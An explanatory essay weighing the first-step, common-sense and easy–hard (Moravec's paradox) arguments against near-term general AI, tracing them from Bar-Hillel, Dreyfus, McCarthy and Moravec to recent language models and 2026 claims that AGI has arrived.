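# The first-step, common-sense and easy–hard arguments against expecting general AI soon

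## The three arguments and the expectation they are aimed at

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Many researchers and company heads expect it soon, and some think it has already arrived. Three arguments against this expectation are older than the systems that prompted it. The first-step argument is that success on a limited task does not show how far away general AI still is. The common-sense argument is that machines lack common sense. The easy–hard argument is that what people find easy is hard for machines, so a machine's success at something people find hard is a poor guide to how close general AI is. Do these arguments still give good reason to discount the expectation, or have recent systems made them obsolete?

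The three arguments concern the timing of general AI and do not show that it is impossible. They offer an explanation for why earlier forecasts failed, which is a reason to suspect that current ones will fail too. Current forecasts range from the claim that general AI already exists, to dates around 2040 in surveys of AI researchers, to some point before 2100.

### Mitchell's paper

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gathered all three arguments in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), a short paper about why people in her field keep expecting too much too soon. She starts with a recurring cycle. In an AI spring, an apparent breakthrough leads researchers to predict rapid progress, and governments and companies invest. Then progress stalls, funding and jobs disappear, and an AI winter begins. The first spring ran through the 1960s, when Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders,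 predicted that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. It ended in the early 1970s, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown how few kinds of problem the simple neural networks of the day could solve, and after official reviews in Britain and the United States had been very negative. Another spring began in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that ran on rules written by human specialists, and was over by the end of the decade. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications.

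The expert systems were brittle, meaning they often could not cope with situations their rules did not cover. Mitchell attributes this to the specialists relying on a great deal of knowledge that they did not know they had and so never wrote down. A third spring began around 2010 with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. She thought the cycle would probably continue.

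She sees four fallacies behind the cycle. One is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, so that any striking result is a step toward general intelligence. Journalists and companies described IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 as such steps. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this belief the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. According to the first-step argument, success on a limited task does not show that general AI is close or that the same approach will lead to it. Similarly, a traveller can order dinner in Hungarian with a phrasebook, and a thicker one would cover more situations, but neither would teach the traveller to speak the language.

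The easy–hard argument is aimed at a different fallacy, the belief that what is easy for people is easy for machines and what is hard for people is hard for machines. People make sense of a scene, chat, or walk down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone, almost without noticing. These turned out to be among the hardest things to get a machine to do, while chess, Go, difficult mathematics and translation between hundreds of languages proved easier. The effort a task takes people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, and a program that beats a grandmaster may be far from matching a toddler's abilities. The argument is also called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who attributed the difference to the very long evolution of perception and movement.

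At the end of the paper, Mitchell identifies common sense as what all these systems have lacked. The common-sense argument is that general AI needs the everyday knowledge people use without thinking, and that machines either lack it or cannot use it reliably. For example, someone watering a neighbour's plants will skip the plastic ones without being told to. For Mitchell, common sense includes both knowing facts and using them to recognise a situation, predict what comes next and act. She thinks it will require infants' basic grasp of space, time, causes, objects and other agents, along with the ability to abstract and draw analogies. She wrote in 2021 that nobody knew how to capture any of this in a machine.

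Mitchell describes two other fallacies. Researchers use human words such as "reading" and "learning" for what programs do, and then come to take those words literally. Most of them also assume that intelligence needs no body, which Mitchell doubts.

The common-sense and easy–hard arguments include claims about what machines cannot do, which can go out of date. Mitchell was writing in mid-2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The first-step argument is harder to overturn because it challenges an inference. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises it, from a talk by Mitchell, as the point that advances in a chess-playing kind of intelligence may not apply to the everyday kind. Because this is only a claim about what may be true, no single success can refute it. Mitchell still considers the goal achievable. In a podcast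 interview about her paper (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 036*), she calls intelligent machines very possible, and the problem a really hard one.

### From written rules to trained models

For a long time, the direct way to try to give a machine common sense was to write down everyday knowledge for it. In 1984, Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc to enter everyday truths in logical form, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. Mitchell says in the interview that this did not give computers common sense.

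Engineers make a language model differently, by training a neural network to predict text. The network is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Engineers take a passage, hide the next word, let the network assign a probability to every candidate, and adjust the numbers so that the actual word becomes more probable. They repeat this over an enormous number of documents. In Mitchell's example, a sentence about driving the car to some place has the place left blank, and "store" makes sense there but "magenta" does not. Nobody writes a rule that people drive to places and not to colours. The network may learn something like that rule because it helps with prediction. But nobody can simply look the rule up in the numbers, so people have to test the model to find out what it has learned.

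Most current models go through a further stage, reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can therefore get better at working through a problem in steps, or at using tools, without written examples to imitate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of its September 2026 model, credits large investments in pretraining (the text-prediction stage), reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its makers intend). Reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check, as with sums that have known results or programs that must pass tests. Those are mostly subjects that people find hard. So although the new training raised the scores, it may well have widened the gap that the easy–hard argument describes.

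Researchers usually test AI systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and compare the systems' scores with each other and with people's. Benchmarks are weak when they allow shortcuts, which are patterns in the test or training data that yield right answers without the ability being tested. Suppose a test asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the answer to most questions containing the word "never" is no. A system that responds only to that word will score well on those questions without understanding the passages. Mitchell discusses a real test called General Language Understanding Evaluation, on which the best machines had passed the human score by 2021. Headlines about this and similar tests announced that computers were better readers than people. She answered that such tests cover only very limited versions of the skills they are named after, and that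 many of them allow shortcuts.

Anyone who holds the common-sense argument can therefore suspect that a high score came from a shortcut. That suspicion is fair if someone finds the shortcut or shows that the score drops sharply on new questions. Without such a check, it could be used to dismiss any evidence against the argument.

### What would count as general AI

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of such claims, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, records the exchange. Marcus's complaint about definitions matters because whether AGI has arrived depends on how it is defined.

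In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), including Marcus, ask whether a system matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and test them with tasks adapted from psychological tests for people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both models got full marks for common-sense knowledge, on questions such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. A system that scores zero on long-term memory storage cannot score above 90% overall. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure mental rather than physical abilities.

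OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A forgetful system might meet this definition if the software around it kept good notes and the work got done. A system that scored 100% on the ten abilities might still not meet it, because an educated adult's general knowledge doesn't include the know-how of a surgeon or a tax lawyer. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe their definition as one of "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". People also do a lot of valuable work with their hands, so the part of the easy–hard argument about walking and handling things is relevant to OpenAI's definition but hardly at all to the psychologists' definition. It is certainly relevant to what Mitchell meant, which she explained in the interview was the ambition of the field's founders, giving the robot housekeeper of films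 as one example.

Forrester and ARC Prize have both assessed whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, using different definitions. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools, and it counts Astra as AGI at the lowest of four stages. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests models on unfamiliar puzzles, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra came close to a perfect score on the foundation's latest puzzles in one of two test set-ups. Forrester cites the same scores, but ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

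### The barrier view and the overturned view

On the barrier view, the three arguments explain past overoptimism and still apply to today's systems. Its holders can accept that Deep Blue won at chess and that expert systems captured some expertise. They think people misjudged what those successes promised, and that high benchmark scores now invite the same mistake. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts AI researcher François Chollet's claim that benchmarks measure skill, which a system can gain from enough training data without any general ability to reason. The remaining gaps also look more like missing abilities than weak performance. Even Forrester, which calls Astra AGI, observes that the model loses what it learns in a session when the session ends, and a person with that problem could not hold most jobs. If the gaps are of this kind, more of the same progress need not close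 them, and recent scores are the wrong basis for a forecast.

Some hold that recent systems have overturned the three arguments by removing the barriers they describe. On this view, text prediction has led far beyond stock phrases, to a single system that converses, writes software and solves competition mathematics without a separate program for each task. In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that current language models are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California San Diego, they sort the evidence into three levels: adequate conversation; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries. They argue that leading models meet the first two levels and that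 very few people meet the third. They add that nobody should expect a machine to be free of error or good at everything, since no person is. Johnson also cites a March 2025 test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans. In 2021, Mitchell had listed conversation among the hardest things for machines.

This case rests partly on what machines now do and partly on dropping the requirement of a body. Chen and colleagues hold that general intelligence does not need one, and point to Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis did not diminish his mind. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story objected that they first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and then treat the tasks that involve movement as a human peculiarity.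 The objection has some force, but it does not weaken the evidence about conversation and expert problems. Because Chen and colleagues do not require physical abilities, a robot that could keep house would add little to their case, but keeping house would be a large part of the test for anyone who shares Mitchell's idea of the goal.

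## The first-step and common-sense arguments as reasoning

The first-step and common-sense arguments both have roots in early research on machine translation. In 1952 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was, by his own account, probably the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on the subject. By the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers and about three million dollars a year. Many of them felt that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, called this an illusion and blamed it partly on early success. Researchers had solved many problems quickly, and an expert reader could often make sense of the rough output. But the solved problems were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

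### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960) makes the main argument in an appendix titled *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. The appendix tells a very short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it. One sentence reads, "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and anyone who knows English well picks the second meaning without thinking. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

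He was answering Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped start the field. Weaver had suggested that one could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they bring knowledge to the text. They know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, so they know which kind of pen could hold a toy box. The story doesn't give the sizes, and neither did the dictionaries and programs of the day.

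Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why one could not just give the machine this knowledge. He said that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all. Bar-Hillel conceded that a machine might be able to make the same inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed a way to get it to make them when a person would.

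He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences come up, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But he thought that as long as they come up sometimes, a human editor has to correct the machine's output, so researchers should design for that partnership instead of waiting for full automation. He also warned against programs that pick the most frequent meaning of each word and produce smooth text that is right perhaps 95% of the time, because readers often couldn't tell which sentences were wrong.

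### The 80% fallacy

In the same appendix, Bar-Hillel used arithmetic to explain why early success misleads people. He considered a twenty-word Russian sentence in which seven or eight words have only one possible English rendering and the average over all twenty is two. He put the number of possible English versions at a few tens of thousands. For instance, if eight words have one rendering, eight have two and four have four, there are 2⁸ × 4⁴ = 65,536 versions. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three candidates for each of the other four, 3⁴ = 81 versions remain, which Bar-Hillel rounded to eighty.

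Cutting the number of versions from 65,536 to 81 settled eight of the twelve ambiguous words, so a third of the decisions remain. The drop of more than 99% overstates the progress because the choices multiply. The remaining decisions are probably the harder ones, since the program's methods did not work on them. Bar-Hillel compared this to what William Bull and two colleagues had called the "80% fallacy". He wrote that the last 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and that a few percent would remain out of reach whatever anyone did.

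The warning applies to benchmarks too. A model whose score rises from 40% to 80% in a year will not necessarily reach 100% in another six months. It is only a warning, though, since researchers have to find out for each task whether the last part is much harder than the rest.

### What became of the claim

Bar-Hillel was right that readers use knowledge of the world to understand the sentence, but a machine can get it right without somebody first writing the encyclopedia he thought it would need.

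Language models pick up much of this knowledge as a by-product of predicting text. In the training documents, playpens appear near toddlers and toys, and writing pens near ink and paper. A model that represents the two kinds of pen differently predicts the surrounding words better, so training favors this. When the model processes the story about Little John, a mechanism called attention lets the other words in the passage affect how it represents "pen". "Toy" and "Little John" make the playpen sense more likely, and the model translates accordingly, without anyone having to enter the size of a playpen. Current models routinely handle sentences of this kind. The toy-box sentence itself is now a poor test, because it has been discussed in print since 1960 and the answer may well be in a model's training data.

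Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen" was never a perfect test, because "toy" and "Little John" in the surrounding text point to a playpen even for a program that knows nothing about sizes and only counts which words tend to occur together. He gives a better example in passing: "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen." Both sentences contain the same words, so a method that only checks which words are nearby has to give "pen" the same meaning in each, though a reader would not. Winograd schemas, a later kind of test, also use pairs of nearly identical sentences.

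Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, revisit Hubert Dreyfus's version of the problem. Dreyfus held that people resolve ambiguities by taking in whole sentences and groups of sentences together. The example is "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A rule-based program that treats each sentence separately may well read "duck" as the bird. A program that works from stored translations gets it right only if it has stored a suitable one. A statistical program might give the verb reading a probability of 0.9 because the word "football" is nearby. Language models take in the whole passage and compute how its words relate to one another. These cases illustrate how each method works, and the probability is not a measured result.

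Centrone and colleagues conclude that language models' strong performance in translation calls Dreyfus's criticism into question, "at least from a purely behaviourist perspective", that is, judging by output alone. They add that current methods do not give a plausible model of how anyone understands a problem as a whole. Output matters most for a forecast, because the forecast is about what machines will be able to do. A difference in the underlying process matters if it leads to failures on other tasks.

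Centrone and colleagues cite a 2023 book reporting that dedicated translation systems often did better than ChatGPT on short and medium-length texts, while ChatGPT did better on long ones. Translation into English generally went better than translation out of it. Several generations of models have come out since, so we can't tell from these results how often translation fails today. Nor do they settle Bar-Hillel's practical claim that high quality requires a human editor, which depends on how common and how serious the remaining errors are. His warning about smooth text still applies, since a language model's mistranslations usually read as fluently as its correct translations.

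### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

Dreyfus extended Bar-Hillel's complaint about translation to AI in general. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, described a pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties in game playing (including chess), problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Translation was his model case, with the earliest success, the most expensive research and, he thought, the clearest failure. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on it in ten years.

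Dreyfus was still making the argument in 2012, which he by then called the "first-step fallacy". He wrote that people who call something a first step have already assumed that a successful last step exists, and that climbing a hill is no assurance that one can reach the sky by continuing. His brother Stuart, an engineer, joked that it was like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) applies the joke to Cog, a project to build a humanoid robot. Rodney Brooks of MIT had built insect-like robots that responded to a few fixed features of their surroundings. He then set out, with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, to build a robot that would speak, handle objects and explore. According to Dreyfus, Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum.

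The monkey joke makes a stronger claim than the 80% fallacy. Bar-Hillel accepted that translation programs had made some progress toward good translation, and warned that the rest would be much harder. Dreyfus claims that AI researchers are using an approach that can't reach their goal, just as a monkey can't reach the moon by climbing trees. If machines cover the last few percent of a task as quickly as the first few, that is good evidence against Bar-Hillel's warning. It is only weak evidence against Dreyfus's claim, since a monkey can keep getting better at climbing trees without reaching the moon. But Dreyfus then needs an independent reason to think that the researchers' approach can't succeed.

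Dreyfus's reason was the problem of common-sense knowledge. Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, believed that a few million facts about everyday objects would solve it, but Dreyfus thought that the real problem "was knowing which facts were relevant in any given situation". One version of this is the frame problem, in which a program has to work out which of its stored facts still hold when something in the world changes. If someone moves a cup from a table to a shelf, its location changes but its colour doesn't. If the cup was holding down a sheet of paper, the paper may now blow away. A program that checked every fact after every change would get slower with each fact it learned.

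Minsky suggested giving programs "frames", descriptions of typical situations such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus objected that a program would first need another frame to recognise that it was at a birthday party, then a frame for choosing that one, and so on without end. He added that researchers in the 1960s and early 1970s had got around the problem by building micro-worlds, artificial settings in which they decided in advance which few features could matter. They expected to extend the same techniques to everyday life, but on Dreyfus's account nobody managed it. This is not surprising if choosing what mattered was the hard part, since the researchers had done that for the programs.

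The argument about an endless regress of frames works against a program that must look up a description before it can recognise anything. A trained neural network has no list of frames to search. Training adjusts how strongly each part of the input affects the output, so the regress does not arise in the form Dreyfus described. A network might still pick out the wrong facts in an unfamiliar situation, but that has to be tested, because the regress argument can't settle it.

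### Facts and the ability to use them

"Common sense" can mean a stock of everyday facts or the ability to use the right ones in a new situation. Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia argument mostly concerns the facts, Dreyfus's point about relevance concerns the ability to use them, and Mitchell uses the term in both senses.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", made an early attempt to give programs the ability to use facts. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) proposed a program called the advice taker, a plan he dated to 1958. He defined a program as having common sense if it can work out, without help, a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it already knows and of any new information.

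His example is a man who sits at his desk at home and wants to go to the airport. The advice taker gets sixteen premises in logical notation, including that the man is at his desk, that the desk and the car are at home, and that the home and the airport are in the same county. Other premises are that one can walk within the home and drive within the county, and that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. From these, the program deduces that the man can get to the airport by walking from his desk to the car and then driving. Because he wants to be at the airport, it concludes that he should start by walking to the car.

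McCarthy knew that the main difficulty was choosing the premises, not making the deduction. The program would take far too long if it applied its deduction routine to everything in its memory, so any intelligence it had would be in the procedures that chose the premises. He sketched a filing system in which the program would look under the goal of being at the airport, then under the goal of getting anywhere, and then under wanting things in general, but he said he could not yet give a complete answer.

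Bar-Hillel was at the conference, and his comments appear with the paper. He said the paper belonged in a proposed Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. He thought the decisive question was how a machine with countless millions of facts in memory would find the ones it needed. He also denied that the conclusion followed, because a taxi might be cheaper, the man might cancel his flight, and the right choice depends on the time, the distance and the speed of the car.

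McCarthy replied that he had meant the example to bring out the kinds of reasoning involved, not to pose a practical problem for the program. He also explained why he hadn't simply told the machine that one can drive from his home to the airport. With n known places in the county there would be n(n−1)/2 such sentences, or 4,950 for a hundred places, and people clearly don't memorize them all. Here he agreed with what Bar-Hillel said elsewhere about the eight chairs. But McCarthy thought that the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that once someone had solved them, making the model more complex would be easy. Bar-Hillel was not persuaded that anyone had taken even the first step. McCarthy was making the inference that the first-step argument questions, and for a long time events did not bear it out.

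Replying to Dreyfus, McCarthy (1986) admitted that the problem of common-sense knowledge was "indeed unsolved to this day", but said that this was not enough to prove it unsolvable. He thought that science simply takes a long time. Researchers had formulated the problem in the 1950s, but it was the late 1970s before they started to formalise non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, people who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety can fly, but change their minds when they hear that Tweety is a penguin.

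The Dreyfus brothers had suggested that there might be no theory of everyday physics simpler than a list of typical cases. A child who plays with liquids and solids for years builds up a store of cases and skilled responses to them. McCarthy objected that this does not explain how people combine facts from different sources. Sherlock Holmes, for example, combined the fact that the dog did not bark with the fact that the horse trainer was its master, and inferred that the trainer had stolen the horse. The training of language models is much more like the child's accumulation of cases than like McCarthy's premises. If a store of cases is all they have, they should do badly on problems that require combining facts in ways unlike anything in their training text.

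Douglas Lenat's Cyc project relied on the stock of facts, and attempted something like the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had thought hardly worth discussing. The title of a 1990 paper by Lenat and colleagues, *CYC: Toward Programs with Common Sense*, echoes McCarthy's. If Mitchell is right that Cyc did not give computers common sense, that still doesn't show which part was missing. The list of facts may have been too short, or a longer list may only have given the program more to search through.

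Language models are a better test case, because a shortage of everyday facts can explain few of their mistakes. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for common-sense knowledge in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. So the common-sense argument has lost most of its force as a claim that machines lack everyday facts. As a claim about how machines use those facts, it needs evidence from tests that put familiar facts in unfamiliar situations. Suppose John collects miniature furniture and keeps a toy box no bigger than a grain of rice inside a hollow fountain pen so that he won't lose it. One day he can't find the box, then remembers that it is in the pen. A system that still translates "pen" as "playpen" knows the usual facts about boxes and pens but has not used what it was told about this box.

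### How much a success should change a forecast

Bayes' rule can help us work out how strong the first-step argument is in a given case. Under this rule, how far evidence should change a belief depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. For illustration, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of general AI within ten years. Then a machine succeeds at something impressive, which was 90% likely if general AI is near. How far this success should change the 10% estimate depends on how likely it was if general AI is not near.

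A 10% forecast that general AI is near means that it is near in 100 of 1,000 possible futures and far off in 900. The success happens in 90 of the 100. If it is 80% likely even when general AI is far off, it also happens in 720 of the 900. General AI is then near in 90 of the 810 futures with the success, so the forecast rises only from 10% to 11%. If the success is only 30% likely when general AI is far off, it happens in 270 of the 900, and the forecast rises to 90 out of 360, or 25%. The table adds two more cases and shows what the forecast should be if the success doesn't happen.

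| Chance of the success if general AI is far off | Forecast after a success | Forecast after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 11% | 5% |
| 30% | 25% | 2% |
| 5% | 67% | 1% |

According to the first-step argument, the celebrated successes belong near the top of the table, because engineers who wanted a chess champion would probably have built one whether or not general AI was near. The monkey belongs in the top row, because monkeys climb trees just as often whether or not anyone is about to go to the moon.

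The argument is only an objection to an inference, so the forecast stays at 10% even in the top row, and someone with other reasons to expect general AI soon can put it higher. Dreyfus went further in 2012, writing that there was no reason to think AI was even possible. That doesn't follow from the first-step argument, because a success that is no evidence that general AI is near is also no evidence that it is far off or impossible.

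The right-hand column is awkward for some sceptics, because anyone who thinks a failure counts heavily against general AI has to accept that a success would have counted in its favour, though not always as heavily. Dreyfus treated the failure of machine translation as a sign that digital computers could not do what people do. Someone who found that convincing in 1965 should have become at least somewhat more optimistic about general AI when machines learned to translate well.

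The strength of the first-step argument therefore depends on how surprising a success would be if general AI were far off, and it is easy to revise that estimate afterwards. Bar-Hillel thought that no imaginable program could work out which pen the box was in, so for anyone who agreed with him, the success belonged in the bottom row or below it. The sentence may never have required common sense, given how strongly the word "toy" hints at the answer. But someone who says this after every success will never learn anything from one. It would be more convincing to identify the shortcut the program used, or to say in advance what would be surprising.

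Small pieces of evidence can also add up. One success that was 80% likely anyway raises the forecast from 10% to only 11%, but ten independent successes would raise it to about 27%. Successes often won't be independent, though. If a single change in training raises ten benchmark scores together, the ten are little more evidence than one. So it matters whether machines have something like a general ability that lifts many scores at once.

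### Replies to Mitchell

Mitchell did not accept GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence, and some readers objected in online discussions soon after her paper came out in 2021. One commenter agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with nearly unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little data. But he thought it misguided to say that GPT-3 wasn't a step, given the importance of few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without further training. For example, a user can type three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, and the model supplies the French.

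This is a good reply. A team can build a chess computer by working on chess, so Deep Blue was quite likely even if general AI was far off. That explanation works less well for a model that does tasks nobody built it for, so GPT-3 belongs lower in the table than Deep Blue. How much lower depends on how new the tasks are. The web is full of vocabulary lists, so it is not much of a surprise when a model completes one.

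In slides for a lecture in January 2022, Mitchell put few-shot learning at the top of her list of major open challenges, followed by generalization, and abstraction and analogy. She illustrated them with the concept of a bridge, including its use in the saying "Don't burn your bridges". She and the commenter probably meant different things by few-shot learning. GPT-3 could pick up a text task from a few examples, but Mitchell was also asking for concepts that carry over to quite different settings.

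A longer reply, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, points out that narrow methods are often useful elsewhere. After machines had mastered chess, researchers could apply the same techniques to other problems that involve searching through possible moves. The reviewer thinks this is how DeepMind got so quickly from AlphaGo, which played Go, to MuZero, which also plays Atari games. That is a fair point against the idea that a narrow success leads nowhere, but these are all games with a definite score, so moving from one to another is little progress toward general AI.

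The reviewer also guesses that a chess program has 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 has 1%. In factors of ten, GPT-3 is then two steps from 100% and three from the chess program, so it is closer to general intelligence. Even if we accept the guesses, this count assumes that getting from 10% to 100% is no harder than getting from 0.001% to 0.01%. Bar-Hillel's 80% fallacy was a warning against this kind of assumption. And the reviewer agrees with Mitchell that the first-step fallacy is real. Researchers fit their methods to particular tasks, which makes their progress look more general than it is, and the reviewer thinks they should expect diminishing returns.

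## The easy–hard argument as reasoning

The easy–hard argument goes further than the first-step argument because it includes the claim that the tasks people find easy will hold machines up. That makes it usable as a forecast, and people often use it to argue that general AI is far off. But if those tasks are hard for machines, some tasks that people find hard may be easy for machines, possibly including mathematics and science.

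### Moravec's claim and Minsky's

Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, wrote that it is comparatively easy to get computers to match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. The history of the field supports this. By 1965 programs could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, recalls the shock when the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely, while the reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen. By 1991 two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move ordinary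 chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

His explanation was evolutionary. Humans and their ancestors have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has organised large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They fail to notice this because they had nothing to compare themselves with until computers came along. They also overlook their skill at seeing and moving, because everyone has it.

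Moravec used "difficulty" to mean the amount of computation a task needs. He roughly estimated that an average computer in 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. Calculations of pi illustrate the gap in arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years working out 707 digits by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong, whereas a computer produced more than a billion digits in 1989.

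Marvin Minsky makes the argument without appealing to evolution. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he says that thousands or perhaps millions of small processes must go into anticipating, planning and predicting, and that they run so automatically that people call the result ordinary common sense. He writes, "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." If he is right, the feeling that a task is easy is a poor guide to how much work the brain does. It doesn't follow that a task that feels hard needs little work, so one can accept Minsky's point without believing that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

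### What Moravec expected

Moravec measured difficulty in computation, so he could estimate how much a machine would need and when it would be affordable. He never concluded that machines would fail to see and walk. His 1999 magazine article *Rise of the Robots* starts with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second in each. An efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take roughly 100 trillion instructions a second.

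This assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, offered Deep Blue as a check. Its chess chips did the work of about 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because he had no independent measure of that fraction.

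Moravec, who gave the paradox its name, was an optimist about general AI. In 1998 he extrapolated from falling computing prices and concluded that cheap hardware for humanlike robots would arrive in the 2020s. In 1999 he expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. *Mind Children* opens with a similar forecast, which Kirkus Reviews quoted, that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) says that in 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale effort could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. Nobody made that effort, and his estimate of the power needed later rose a hundredfold.

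Moravec also expected progress to come in a particular order. In his 1991 scheme, robots with a reptile's brainpower do simple jobs from about 2000 to 2010. Robots that learn like small mammals follow by 2020, robots that rehearse tasks in simulation by 2030, and robots that reason by 2040. Machines that can replace people in every essential task, including research, come after 2050. Although research is abstract work, it comes this late because the reasoning programs of the day needed small amounts of clean information prepared by people. He thought a robot's model of its surroundings would eventually supply this information.

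Language models instead got most of their information about the world from text, and they were conversing and solving olympiad problems before robots had mastered ordinary chores. No robot on sale in 2010 cooked dinner from fresh ingredients, one of the jobs Moravec had listed for the first generation. He was right that everyday physical skill would be hard, though he still expected it too soon. He seems to have been wrong that conversation and expert problem-solving would have to come after it.

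He also said in 1999 that it would count against his view if robots still lacked some human or animal skill once they had enough computing power to match the whole brain, because that would mean brains have some fundamental ability that computers lack. Computers now have about that much power. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, about as many as a single H100, a common AI chip. So a lack of raw speed no longer explains very well why robots are clumsy. But the cause could still be poor algorithms or too little training data, rather than an ability that no computer could have.

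### Narayanan's critique and the missing tasks

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would rate how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines and plot the two ratings against each other, but choosing the sample is a problem.

Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe. Programmers solve thousands of these without much discussion. Many others are hard for both, such as picking hit songs, predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script, and researchers seldom discuss them because they make so little progress. Narayanan counts soccer as easy for people and hard for machines, while searching the web is hard for people and easy for machines. Soccer interests researchers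 because people show that the skill is possible, and web search interests companies because it is useful. Anyone who looks only at the tasks researchers talk about will get the impression that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

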